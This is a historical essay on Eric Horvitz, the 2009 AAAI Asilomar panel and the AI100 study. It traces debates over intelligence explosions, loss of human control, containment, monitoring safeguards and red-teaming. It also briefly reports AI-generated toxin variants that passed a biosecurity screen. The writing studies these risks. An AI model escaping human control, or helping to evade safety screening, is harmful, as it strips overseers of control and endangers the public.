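# Eric Horvitz and the 2009 Asilomar panel on long-term AI futures: what it concluded and how his views and the field have changed

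## The 2008–2009 panel: why it was called and what it concluded

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is an American computer scientist who also holds a medical degree. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society for AI researchers, he convened about 25 colleagues to consider how AI might affect society in the long run. The group, called the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures (the "2009 panel" in this report), met at Asilomar on the Californian coast in February 2009. That August, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University, published an interim report a few pages long. People mostly remember the panel for doubting that machines would escape human control, but a good part of the report concerns more ordinary problems, such as malware and legal liability.

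### Explosions and singularities

The idea of runaway machine intelligence was already more than forty years old. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces it to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", better than any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, later named the resulting upheaval the "singularity". "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," Vinge wrote in 1993, a line Marcus Hutter used as the epigraph to *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The inventor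 Ray Kurzweil then popularized the term "singularity".

Whether machines designing machines would really explode depends on how long each round takes. Ord retells a toy model that Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, published in 1985. Suppose machines do all the research, and each new generation works twice as fast as the one before. If the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The running total goes 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, and it never passes 4:

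2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After ten generations, about a day and a half of the four years remains, and an unlimited number of later generations fit into that time.

If every generation takes two years, however clever the machines become, a hundred generations need two hundred years, and there is no date by which all of them have happened. That is not an explosion in Solomonoff's sense, although Ord points out that ability could still grow faster than exponentially if each machine improved on the last by a widening margin. Shrinking intervals don't guarantee an explosion either. If generations take 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on, each is shorter than the last, but their total still grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. "Intelligence explosion" can therefore mean several different things, as some of the 2009 panelists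 had also noticed.

### The charge and the people

AAAI asked the panel to consider "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect of machines with human-level abilities or better, and to review and respond to concerns about people losing control of them. The panel was also to look at social, economic, legal and ethical questions, and to consider what people could usefully do in advance, including whether researchers needed guidelines or whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave. The terms of reference mention Good and Vinge, Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, and films about machines that escape control. They also include plans for a report on "the myths and potential realities" behind public anxiety.

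That anxiety was a large part of why the panel existed. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that some panelists saw a growing sense of urgency among non-experts, citing Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and the film then in production. AI researchers themselves had mostly avoided the subject, so it took some willingness for the society's president to raise it. The report of a later presidential panel, AAAI (2025), attributes this reluctance to several "winters", when over-promising led to disappointment and researchers concluded that it was wiser not to speculate about the future. Seven of the 2009 members, including Horvitz and Selman, also served on the later panel.

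The 25 members, counting the two chairs, were well-known researchers. They included Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Barbara Grosz of Harvard, Andrew Ng, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun, who had built a self-driving car named Stanley. They split into three focus groups:

- Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines, under David McAllester, head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago
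- Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing, under Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California
- Ethical and Legal Challenges, under David Waltz of Columbia University

Most of the work happened at a distance. Horvitz and Selman describe several months of discussion by email and phone before anyone met in person. AAAI dates the meeting itself to 21–22 February 2009, and the caption to its group photograph names nineteen people, so about a quarter of the panel seems to have stayed away. (The New York Times later gave the date as 25 February. The society's own date is probably the right one.)

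In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, the new technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. Scientists still cite that meeting as a model of a profession policing itself. Horvitz and Selman said they chose the site "primarily because it is simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and secondarily for its symbolism. They shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to write something as crisp and readable for the public as the 1975 report.

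The co-chairs wrote that the symbolism ended there. The biologists had met in a hurry, during a moratorium on their own research, because they had suddenly become able to alter genetic material. AI in 2009 had seen no moratorium and no comparable shock. The co-chairs described "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", so gradual that the field's own scientists found the pace a little disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years later, Selman explained further why the cases differ. Gene-splicing experiments posed an immediate risk to people in the laboratory and the population outside, which physical containment largely addressed. AI researchers might agree to ban a particular product, such as autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder because driverless cars and trading systems use the same methods.

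### The interim report, group by group

McAllester's group considered the large fears and hopes about AI. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on controlling the behaviour of autonomous systems, some of which Horvitz and Selman compared to a formal version of Asimov's laws. They thought the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked the many smaller opportunities and problems in between. In a widely quoted verdict, the group reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. It suggested that scientists tell people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why researchers felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer-term problems.

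The panel also called for research, which most retellings leave out. Its members shared a sense that more work would be valuable on understanding and verifying the range of things a complex computer system might do, to minimize surprises. Verifying a system means establishing in advance that it stays within certain bounds, for example that an autopilot never commands a particular manoeuvre, whatever its sensor readings. Five years later, in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, a memo setting out his plan for a standing study at Stanford, Horvitz (2014) named theorem proving, decision theory and program verification as the tools for this, and added that progress would bear on worries about loss of control. Some panelists also wanted more work on the intelligence explosion, including a better definition of the term and a classification of the different kinds of "accelerating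 intelligences", which researchers could use to work out how likely each kind was and what risks it carried. Ord's distinction between shrinking and constant generation times is an example of such work.

This request is in tension with the advice about reassuring the public. If nobody had yet precisely defined an intelligence explosion or the conditions that would produce one, it is hard to see on what basis anyone could tell the public that it was unlikely. A panelist might have answered, perhaps rightly, that every version proposed so far looked implausible and that better definitions would only give firmer grounds for doubt, but the co-chairs did not make that argument in print.

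The subject of Tambe's group was the nature and timing of disruptive advances. In the interim report, Horvitz and Selman call it the subgroup on shorter-term challenges. They give no dates for anything, but they do list fairly concrete research goals. The group wanted AI methods that protect privacy while letting companies personalise their services. It also wanted machines that work well alongside people, pass control back and forth smoothly, and can explain their reasoning, their goals and how unsure they are.

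It also worried about crime. Future viruses and worms might learn and reason, draw on more and more sources of information about a person or organisation, and study the target for a long time before doing something damaging, possibly in secret. The co-chairs knew of no such attack, but they recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any evidence of one appeared, a more precautionary position than the panel took on superintelligence. By 2014 Horvitz was calling this threat "criminal AI" and counting states among its possible perpetrators.

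Two later slide decks add a finding that is not in the interim report. In a 2015 conference talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz listed among the panel's results the possibility of technical surprises that bring a jump in capability, with deep learning as the example. Horvitz (2016), in a deck with the same title, reported that the panel advised people to be ready for a jump in machine learning. Both decks were made after deep learning had taken off, so hindsight may have influenced how Grosz and Horvitz remembered the panel's conclusions.

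Waltz's group considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as those about medical treatment or weapons targeting. It asked how far existing law would apply, and who would be liable when an autonomous system did something damaging that nobody foresaw. The group also discussed how people might be affected by robots or on-screen characters that express moods and appear to care for them when, as the co-chairs put it, "such feelings do not exist in reality". It recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and lawyers.

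The panel had barely done so itself. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) noted that nobody at Asilomar came from machine ethics, the small field that studies how to build moral constraints into machines. They were hardly neutral, having just published a book on the subject, but the membership list supports their claim, and the co-chairs described the panel as a group of computer scientists.

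### Pasadena and the newspapers

The panel presented its work publicly a month before the interim report came out. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) announces a one-hour session on 15 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena, with Horvitz and Selman moderating and six panelists presenting highlights. The six included Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose group had dealt with the intelligence explosion.

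New Scientist covered the briefing on 27 July under the headline "Smart machines: What's the worst that could happen?" According to the magazine, the researchers agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle but disagreed widely about when it would arrive, with estimates ranging from 20 to 1,000 years. They doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow, because no existing project seemed capable of leading to self-improving systems.

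A range of 20 to 1,000 years is so wide that it says almost nothing about timing. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence gave median dates of 2020, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that an AI could pass a Turing test, that is, pass for a person in conversation. The survey shows that other researchers at the time were willing to give numerical estimates. It is not evidence that the panel was at odds with the field, because people who attend a conference on general AI presumably expect it sooner than most of their colleagues do.

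The New York Times had already reported on the panel on 25 July. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, a page on Horvitz's website, lists the story as "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". John Markoff's article opened with computer scientists who were impressed and alarmed by progress in AI and were debating whether to limit research. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists, wrote in *The Singularity* (2009) that the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story".

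The interim report contained much less alarm than the newspaper article and no proposal to limit research. But Markoff had some basis for raising the subject. The terms of reference include loss of control and guidelines for research, and Horvitz's 2016 slides list "research guidelines, relevance of containment" among the panel's longer-term findings. Containment does not appear in the interim report. The discussion at Asilomar may well have been closer to the newspaper's version than the published summary suggests.

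Horvitz did not sound alarmed in the article. He told Markoff that technologists were taking over the role of religion, with ideas "resonating in some ways with the same idea of the Rapture". In some Christian belief, the Rapture is the moment when the faithful rise to heaven. Horvitz was describing how talk of the singularity affects people, and we can't tell from the remark whether he thought the underlying argument was wrong.

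### Disagreement inside the panel

The panel's "overall skepticism" covered a range of opinion. The clearest dissent came from McAllester, who chaired the group that had studied the question. He told Fortnow in July 2009 that there would be two milestones. One was "operational sentience", the point at which people can converse easily with computers, and he expected people to notice it when automated help lines became helpful. The other was "the AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer repeatedly bootstraps itself into a better version, the same idea as Good's explosion. McAllester would not commit to a date for the chain reaction but said it could come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually. Fortnow disagreed entirely because he believed that people think in ways no computer ever can.

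The meeting made at least one participant, Mitchell, more concerned, though his concerns were closer to those of Tambe's group than to McAllester's. He told the New York Times that he had gone to Asilomar optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil and other prophets of radical change were far off the mark. He left wanting to speak out more, above all about how much personal data companies and governments were collecting.

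The later slides discuss such differences more openly than the interim report. Horvitz listed "differences on concerns on rise of superintelligence" as a finding, and Grosz mentioned differences of opinion among AI researchers about loss of control. Selman recalled a general mood in favour of careful study, with "no high urgency for immediate action". He wrote that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panelists felt they were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. None of these accounts includes a vote or count of opinions, so it is not known how many panelists leaned towards McAllester's view.

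### The missing rationale

The most common complaint about the report was that it gave a conclusion without an argument. Some readers looked for a published justification of the panel's doubts and found none. The harshest criticism came in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which uses the panel as its example of "AI Risk Deniers", people who reject any concern about AI, even about systems already in use. That label is unfair, because the panel asked for research on verifying behaviour and for defences against malware that did not yet exist.

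The narrower complaint is stronger. McAllester's group had proposed sharing with the public "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but it never appeared. The interim report comes closest with the remark about graceful and slightly disappointing progress, which Horvitz and Selman made while explaining how 2009 differed from 1975. New Scientist gave the other reason, that nobody was working on anything likely to improve itself. Both observations describe the field in 2009, and they are decent grounds for thinking an intelligence explosion was not close. But they have little bearing on Good's argument, which concerns what happens once machines take over the research, because slow progress by human researchers is weak evidence about that.

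Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, made a related point in one of two commentaries on the interim report. Springer published them in 2012 with a reprint of the report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Arel read the report as reflecting the field's "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. He argued that one might still come before long, and gave deep machine learning as an example of what neuroscience was already inspiring. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and to start asking how long people would have before they could no longer control its course. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

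The other commentary, by Vinge, was surprisingly friendly. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was valuable, and thought that this and continued discussion were the most important measures for a good outcome. He did not think anyone needed to be a lone voice warning about the singularity, since more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

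In August 2009 the co-chairs wrote that the final report "has not yet been issued", and the 2012 reprint repeats the sentence. AAAI's page on the panel, still online in 2026, has the interim report, the slides from Pasadena and a link to the New York Times story. It lists no final report, and almost certainly none ever appeared.

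## From the panel to a hundred-year study: Horvitz's account, 2010–2021

Five years after the interim report, Horvitz founded a much larger project on the same subject, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University. His 2014 framing memo for the project contains his fullest known account of the panel, which is only a few paragraphs long.

In his memo, Horvitz describes a more cheerful meeting than the interim report does. He writes that participants were optimistic overall about the value AI would keep delivering, and that each group picked out concerns for further study. He credits the panel with work on legal liability, criminal malware and keeping autonomous systems within safe bounds. He never mentions its best-known conclusion, scepticism about an intelligence explosion, even in the passage on loss of control. The omission may mean nothing, because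 he was writing an agenda and didn't need to summarize old findings.

### Why a hundred years, and why a university

Horvitz thought many of the questions the panel had raised were too big for a single study. He wanted a programme that could look far ahead and build up an archive, so that each new group could build on earlier work. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) give the many positive responses to the panel as another reason for the programme. They add that Horvitz had meant the panel mainly as a discussion within the field, whereas AI100 was to involve other disciplines and the wider public. This partly addressed the complaint that computer scientists had dominated at Asilomar.

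Horvitz chose a university as the most stable host. He approached Stanford, where he had earned his doctorate and medical degree, in early 2014, and it accepted the proposal that June. Stanford was strong in AI, decision science, law, medicine, ethics and neuroscience. Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015) quotes Russ Altman, a Stanford professor on the first Standing Committee, who said that nobody could know what "artificial intelligence" would mean in fifty or seventy years, but "it's a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around". Horvitz and his wife, Mary, paid for the study themselves. He was running Microsoft Research's main laboratory at the time, so housing the study at a university also put some distance between it and a company with a large commercial interest in AI.

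A Standing Committee with rotating membership oversees AI100. Every five years it recruits a Study Panel and may give it terms of reference. The panel spends about a year assessing how AI and its effects on society have developed, then publishes a report and presents it in public. The committee is then responsible for getting the findings to people who can use them. It can also commission special studies between the main reports. Stanford keeps a public archive of reports and deliberations, which makes it possible to answer one of the questions Horvitz set, how well researchers had predicted AI's progress in the past. The 2009 panel left only a short report and some slides, with no agreed dates or probabilities to check later.

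The memo lists eighteen topics, with loss of control fourteenth. Some come directly from the Asilomar panel, but Horvitz also asks about machines that covertly persuade people to vote differently, competitive pressure to build autonomous weapons, and whether a computer could one day be conscious. He also asks whether a system that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is a machine, a point he raised again in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015).

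### Loss of control in 2009 and 2014

In 2009 the group that studied loss of control advised scientists to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely. In the memo, Horvitz left the likelihood open, asking, "Are such dystopic outcomes possible? If so, how might these situations arise?" He also asked what people could do in advance and what research would help them understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He thought such research might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or how to make them less likely.

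He also distinguishes two routes to losing control, a rapid rise to a "singularity" and a "slow, insidious course of refinement". The reasons people gave for the panel's doubts, such as the absence of any project that might improve itself, mostly concern the rapid route. Someone could reject Good's intelligence explosion entirely and still worry that people would hand over control a little at a time.

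Much of the 2009 outlook remains in the memo, though. Horvitz still treats public fear as a problem in its own right. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he writes. He also asks what underlies fears of superintelligence, and whether anxiety that "some consider premature or erroneous" could slow or stop valuable research.

He also expected that delays in using AI would do more harm than the dangers people were warning about. His main example was medicine, where machine learning could already improve care but hospitals had been slow to adopt it, and patients were dying as a result. The argument is serious, but Horvitz gives no figures for either side, and the comparison depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which was one of the questions he wanted AI100 to study. His view that delay would "likely" prove worse is best read as a provisional judgement, made before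 the research he was asking for.

Horvitz's views had probably changed less than the two documents suggest when read side by side. Some panelists had already wanted more research on the intelligence explosion in 2009, and an agenda for a hundred-year study naturally consists of questions. Horvitz had also argued for such research well before the memo. In a January 2011 interview with NPR, the American public radio network, he said that scientific study of superintelligence would be valuable even if people thought loss of control improbable, because it would be so damaging if it happened.

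This is ordinary decision theory, which is Horvitz's own field. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a trillion dollars. The expected loss is a billion dollars, so research that cut the risk by 1% would be worth ten million. Someone can accept this reasoning while thinking the danger is remote, so Horvitz's support for research is weak evidence of how likely he thought loss of control was.

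### Selman's account of a change in sentiment

Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair, described a bigger shift. His slides on the intelligence explosion are undated, but the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk for the afternoon of Sunday 4 January 2015. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the conference in San Juan. Selman spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", as did Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had just published *Superintelligence*. Vinge was on the discussion panel. Horvitz and Selman were both on the organizing committee, where they were listed as co-chairs of the 2009 panel.

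Selman told the audience that there had been little sense of urgency in 2009, but that five years later "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For fifty years researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world. Selman said that even Stanley, the self-driving car of 2005, drove around "blind". Once computers could recognize what they saw and heard, researchers could apply their existing methods to real surroundings, and Selman expected this combination to be a "game changer".

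He also pointed to commercial investment on a scale new to the field and to deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed far more data and computing power than researchers had then. All this casts doubt on the co-chairs' 2009 remark about graceful, rather slow progress. Selman added that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. That is hard to reconcile with the later slides in which Grosz and Horvitz recalled the panel warning of a jump in machine learning.

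Selman cited no survey, so his account of the change in mood is an informed impression. He also thought the hard problems were still unsolved. One of his examples was a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" means the table, but working that out takes common sense about materials, and he listed common sense among the important unknowns. He reported no agreement among researchers about what to do. He himself preferred safeguards, either provable limits on a system's behaviour or separate AI modules that would monitor it while it ran.

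### Horvitz in public, 2015–2017

Horvitz made his best-known remark on the subject later that month, in a video marking his Feigenbaum Prize, an AAAI award for AI research. He said of the concern that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned weeks earlier that AI could end the human race, and the BBC presented the two men as opponents in *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*.

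In his next sentence, which usually gets less attention, he said that people would be "very proactive" in how they put AI systems to use, and that the benefits would be incredible. So his confidence rested at least partly on expecting people to take precautions. He was more guarded in a post for Microsoft about the prize, where he called for vigilance about risks. He wrote that systems that steer cars or control surgical robots must act safely and in line with people's goals, even in situations nobody had foreseen, and that there was "much work to be done". He did not mention the 2009 panel in either statement about control, and we can't tell whether he had it in mind.

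In a radio discussion on 10 April, Horvitz complained that the press had exaggerated his disagreement with Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, who had voiced worries about superintelligence. He said that he and Gates had talked for quite a while and agreed that the issues needed attention. "We shouldn't just march ahead in a carefree manner," he said, though he remained "largely optimistic" (quoted in Galef 2015, *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*).

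Horvitz set out his reasoning most fully in work with Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI. The first version was a January 2015 essay, which they introduced in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes long-range computing research. According to ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*, they wrote in the essay that doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". *Rise of Concerns About AI*, the version they published in October 2015, omits that line.

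In the October article, Dietterich and Horvitz gave an argument against the intelligence explosion that the 2009 interim report lacked. They wrote that a chain reaction of self-improving machines runs counter to what researchers understood about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. They don't spell this out, but the reasoning is presumably roughly as follows. Suppose a machine has to find the best combination of *n* yes-or-no choices by checking all 2ⁿ combinations. Each additional choice doubles the work, so a successor a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more choices in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If designing better AI is like that, each improvement yields less than the last and the chain reaction dies out.

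The argument has some force against an explosion without limit, but it is a weaker reason to think that machines will not far surpass people. Human brains work under the same limits and manage by approximation and shortcuts, and a cleverer machine might find a better method than checking everything. The theory does not imply that the limit is near human ability. Dietterich and Horvitz said that nobody had explored the possibility formally in any depth, and that machines redesigning themselves might still make "significant jumps in competencies".

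They also separated loss of control from superintelligence. An autonomous system with access to financial markets, large weapons or equipment for synthesizing molecules, they wrote, could be dangerous without being particularly intelligent if people did not supervise it properly. The two men urged computer scientists to investigate loss of control "via any pathway", even if the scientists judged the risks to be very small and distant, and to develop safety practices to neutralize or minimize any significant risk they found. They named the 2009 panel and AI100 as models for this kind of work.

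But Dietterich and Horvitz put more weight on nearer dangers: software bugs, cyberattacks, misunderstood instructions, clumsy handovers between people and machines, and AI's effects on jobs and wealth. They named the problem of misunderstood instructions after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the folk tale about a magical servant that follows orders too literally. A passenger who tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible does not want it to drive at 125 miles an hour. An AI system should therefore work out what people intend, and ask when it is unsure. They regarded many stories of runaway superintelligence as variations on this problem. On that view, the distant worry is much closer to everyday engineering, although a superintelligence that understood what people wanted and did not care would be a different problem.

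In January 2016 Horvitz and Selman spoke at a symposium at New York University. Tegmark (2016), in *The Future of AI*, reports that Horvitz thought human-level AI might be quite far off because "we know so little about the magic of the human mind". Selman said that a good number of AI researchers could imagine systems covering, say, 90% of human intelligence within a few decades. The two differed in emphasis, but their statements don't strictly conflict, since Selman was describing other people's expectations and a few decades might count as "quite far off".

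Horvitz's tone had changed little by July 2017, when he wrote the editorial *AI, People, and Society* for the journal *Science*. In the text that the Computing Community Consortium (2017) posted, he acknowledged surprising jumps in the accuracy of deep learning but said that many human abilities still mystified AI scientists. He wrote that fears of superintelligence and loss of control echoed "themes from age-old stories".

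### The AI100 reports of 2016 and 2021

AI100's first Standing Committee included Horvitz and two other members of the 2009 panel, Tom Mitchell and Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee. They had expected several years to prepare a first report. But within months of the launch in December 2014, according to Grosz and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, AI was entering daily life so quickly that the committee shortened the schedule. It recruited seventeen people under Stone, and they drafted much of the text in a single day in February 2016.

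The result was AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). Its preface says that AI100 was "modeled on" the 2009 panel, which it calls the "AAAI Asilomar Study", and credits the panel's short report with generating wide interest and debate. It omits the report's conclusions on superintelligence. The preface also includes scholars of philosophy and law among the participants, whereas the co-chairs had described a group of computer scientists. It describes a three-day meeting, but AAAI's dates cover two days.

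The Study Panel was blunter about threats to humanity than Horvitz had been in the memo. It found no cause for concern that AI was "an imminent threat to humankind", reasoning that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own or was likely to do so soon. It gave no reason for its much stronger claim that "there is no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible".

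The Standing Committee had asked about life in a typical North American city over the next fifteen years, so the memo's longer-term questions about loss of control largely fell outside the assignment. In a 2018 article, Grosz and Stone called general-purpose AI "science fiction" and explained that the authors had deliberately given little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic.

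None of this should be taken as Horvitz's own opinion. He sat on the committee that framed the question, and the Study Panel thanked that committee for its input, but he was not one of the report's seventeen authors. He was even less involved in the second report, because he left the Standing Committee in 2019, but he did influence its form. He had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line, and the committee responded with a set of standing questions that every future panel could answer, including the panel whose report AI100 has announced for 2026.

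A new Study Panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, answered them in AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021). The report reprints the 2016 account of the Asilomar meeting word for word. The panel wrote that the field was "still far from producing fully general AI systems", but it saw important progress in systems that learn without human labelling, handle many kinds of problem and carry skills over to new tasks. Its summary of the most pressing dangers lists biased decisions, disinformation, excessive trust in machines and the belief that AI can fix everything, but does not mention superintelligence or loss of control. The panel also thought that general methods such as deep learning were running into limits, and that their recent dominance "may be coming to an end".

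## Horvitz's views in the years of large language models, 2022–2026

Horvitz tried GPT-4 about seven months before the public could. GPT-4 is a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text by predicting the next word. OpenAI built it, with heavy investment from Microsoft. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, dates his first tests to August 2022. (Elsewhere he has said early 2022 and the autumn of 2022, but August is the most specific date and probably the right one.)

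Horvitz gave a Tanner Lecture on Human Values, "Arc of Intelligence: Humanity and its Tools of Reason and Imagination", at the University of Michigan on 2 November, while the model was still confidential and four weeks before ChatGPT came out. The organizers wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Values, U-M Obert C. Tanner Lecture* that human intelligence had inspired AI for decades, and asked what people could now do with it. The university's *Tanner Symposium* (2022) lists the philosopher Peter Railton and researchers in computer science and psychology among the panelists who discussed the lecture the next day.

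In April 2026 Horvitz told Lloyd Minor, dean of Stanford's medical school and host of the podcast The Minor Consult, that he had expected GPT-4 to bring incremental improvements and instead saw "a qualitative jump". The model could move between medicine, law, programming and abstract reasoning, often without any training for the particular task. In 2009 he and Selman had described AI's progress as graceful and gradual. His remarks to Minor are his clearest admission that this progress had exceeded his expectations.

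He got permission to show the confidential model to experts in many fields, and later published twenty of their essays as the "AI Anthology". He also co-wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a long paper on what GPT-4 could and couldn't do. Mathews (2023) interviewed him about the paper that April for the Fortune article *Microsoft's chief scientific officer, one of the world's leading A.I. experts*. He said that nobody on the team had expected a system without visual training to be able to draw. GPT-4 could also prove in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes, and then fail at multiplication. He was unsure whether large language models would lead to the general intelligence that AI researchers had always wanted.

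### Two open letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that urged companies to stop developing more powerful systems for six months. More than 20,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Bart Selman, Horvitz's co-chair in 2009.

Horvitz told Mathews that he respected the signatories and found their concern reasonable, but disagreed with them. He thought the request was ill-defined, since it was unclear which activities should stop and why. He also doubted that a pause was feasible and thought six months would not achieve much. He preferred "an acceleration of research and development", with more investment in understanding, guiding and even regulating AI.

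The complaint about vagueness is fair, but accelerating research is not an obvious alternative to a pause. If AI's abilities are growing faster than people's understanding of them, as Horvitz wrote a year later, speeding up both equally widens the gap. His proposal works only if research on understanding speeds up more, and he did not explain how competing companies would make that happen.

He and Selman did agree on a second letter that year, which nineteen current and former leaders of AAAI signed. The signers included Mitchell and Grosz, who had also been on the 2009 panel. They offered "a balanced perspective" and asked for research on both short-term and longer-term effects. They listed errors, bias, threats to privacy, criminal uses and lost jobs as concerns, but did not mention loss of control.

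Horvitz also told Mathews that he was "least concerned" about "science-fiction-centric notions" of AI taking over and outsmarting people in a way they could not escape. He worried most about people using AI for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation. A month later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which Horvitz signed. The one-sentence statement begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) dates it to 30 May. Microsoft published *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (2023), Horvitz's introduction to the anthology, on the same day.

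His two positions are compatible. The signatories gave no probability and named no mechanism, so someone could agree with the statement while worrying mainly about terrorists using AI to design a virus. Horvitz had also argued since at least 2011 that people should study even improbable catastrophes. Still, "global priority" is much stronger language than he had used in 2009 or 2014.

### Loss of control as a research priority

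The following year Horvitz did name a mechanism, in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which sets out ten priorities for AI research and policy. His three co-authors were the current, past and incoming chairs of the AI100 Standing Committee. The tenth priority is catastrophic outcomes, such as engineered pathogens, "inescapable dependencies" on AI and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". Horvitz and his co-authors wanted researchers to simulate such outcomes, build in failsafes and "red team" the threats by playing the attacker to find weaknesses. They did not estimate how likely these outcomes were.

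Horvitz and his 2024 co-authors also went further on regulation than he had in 2023. He had told Mathews that it would be healthiest to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. A housing regulator, for example, might check whether a landlord's software discriminates against applicants. In 2024, he and his co-authors also wanted laws to "preclude deployment of powerful AI systems" whose makers had not met standards of due diligence, so that a regulator could stop a system before any landlord used it. Because the list was joint, it is not certain how far the change reflects Horvitz's own thinking, though he was its first author.

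In *A Moment in Time for AI*, from June 2024, Horvitz wrote that researchers did not understand the systems they were building. He had spent his early career on AI based on probability, where people can inspect the reasoning. For example, if 1% of patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, then among 1,000 patients, 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones will test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108, or about 8%, chance of being sick. A doctor who doubts the answer can ask where the 1% or the 10% came from. In a large neural network, the knowledge is spread over billions of numbers, and usually no single number stands for anything a doctor would recognize.

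Horvitz wrote that much of how these models work in detail "remains a mystery", and that researchers now had to study them much as biologists study nervous systems. He hoped that over the next decade researchers would connect their observations to well-understood theories of inference and action. For him this was partly a loss, because AI had moved from methods he had helped develop, which people could follow, to methods that worked better but that nobody fully understood.

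The essay also contains his most direct recent comments on the 2009 panel. He wrote that the "clear value of the discussions and collaborations" led him to found AI100. He did not mention the panel's doubts about an intelligence explosion or say whether he still shared them. He also gave Asilomar's symbolism as the reason for choosing it, though in 2009 he and Selman had called that symbolism secondary.

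### MIT, October 2025

In a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 29 October 2025, Horvitz was hopeful about medicine and worried about biosecurity. According to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025), he described how his team had used AI to generate variants of a toxin, which a biotech company's screening system then marked as safe. A government official suggested calling this flaw the first "zero-day" for AI and biosecurity, a term for a flaw that attackers could exploit before defenders have a fix. The official also advised against distributing the team's paper, and the team held it back.

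The 2009 panel had asked for this kind of work when it recommended defences against intelligent malware before anyone had seen an attack. By 2025 Horvitz could support his argument about misuse with a demonstrated weakness instead of a hypothetical one.

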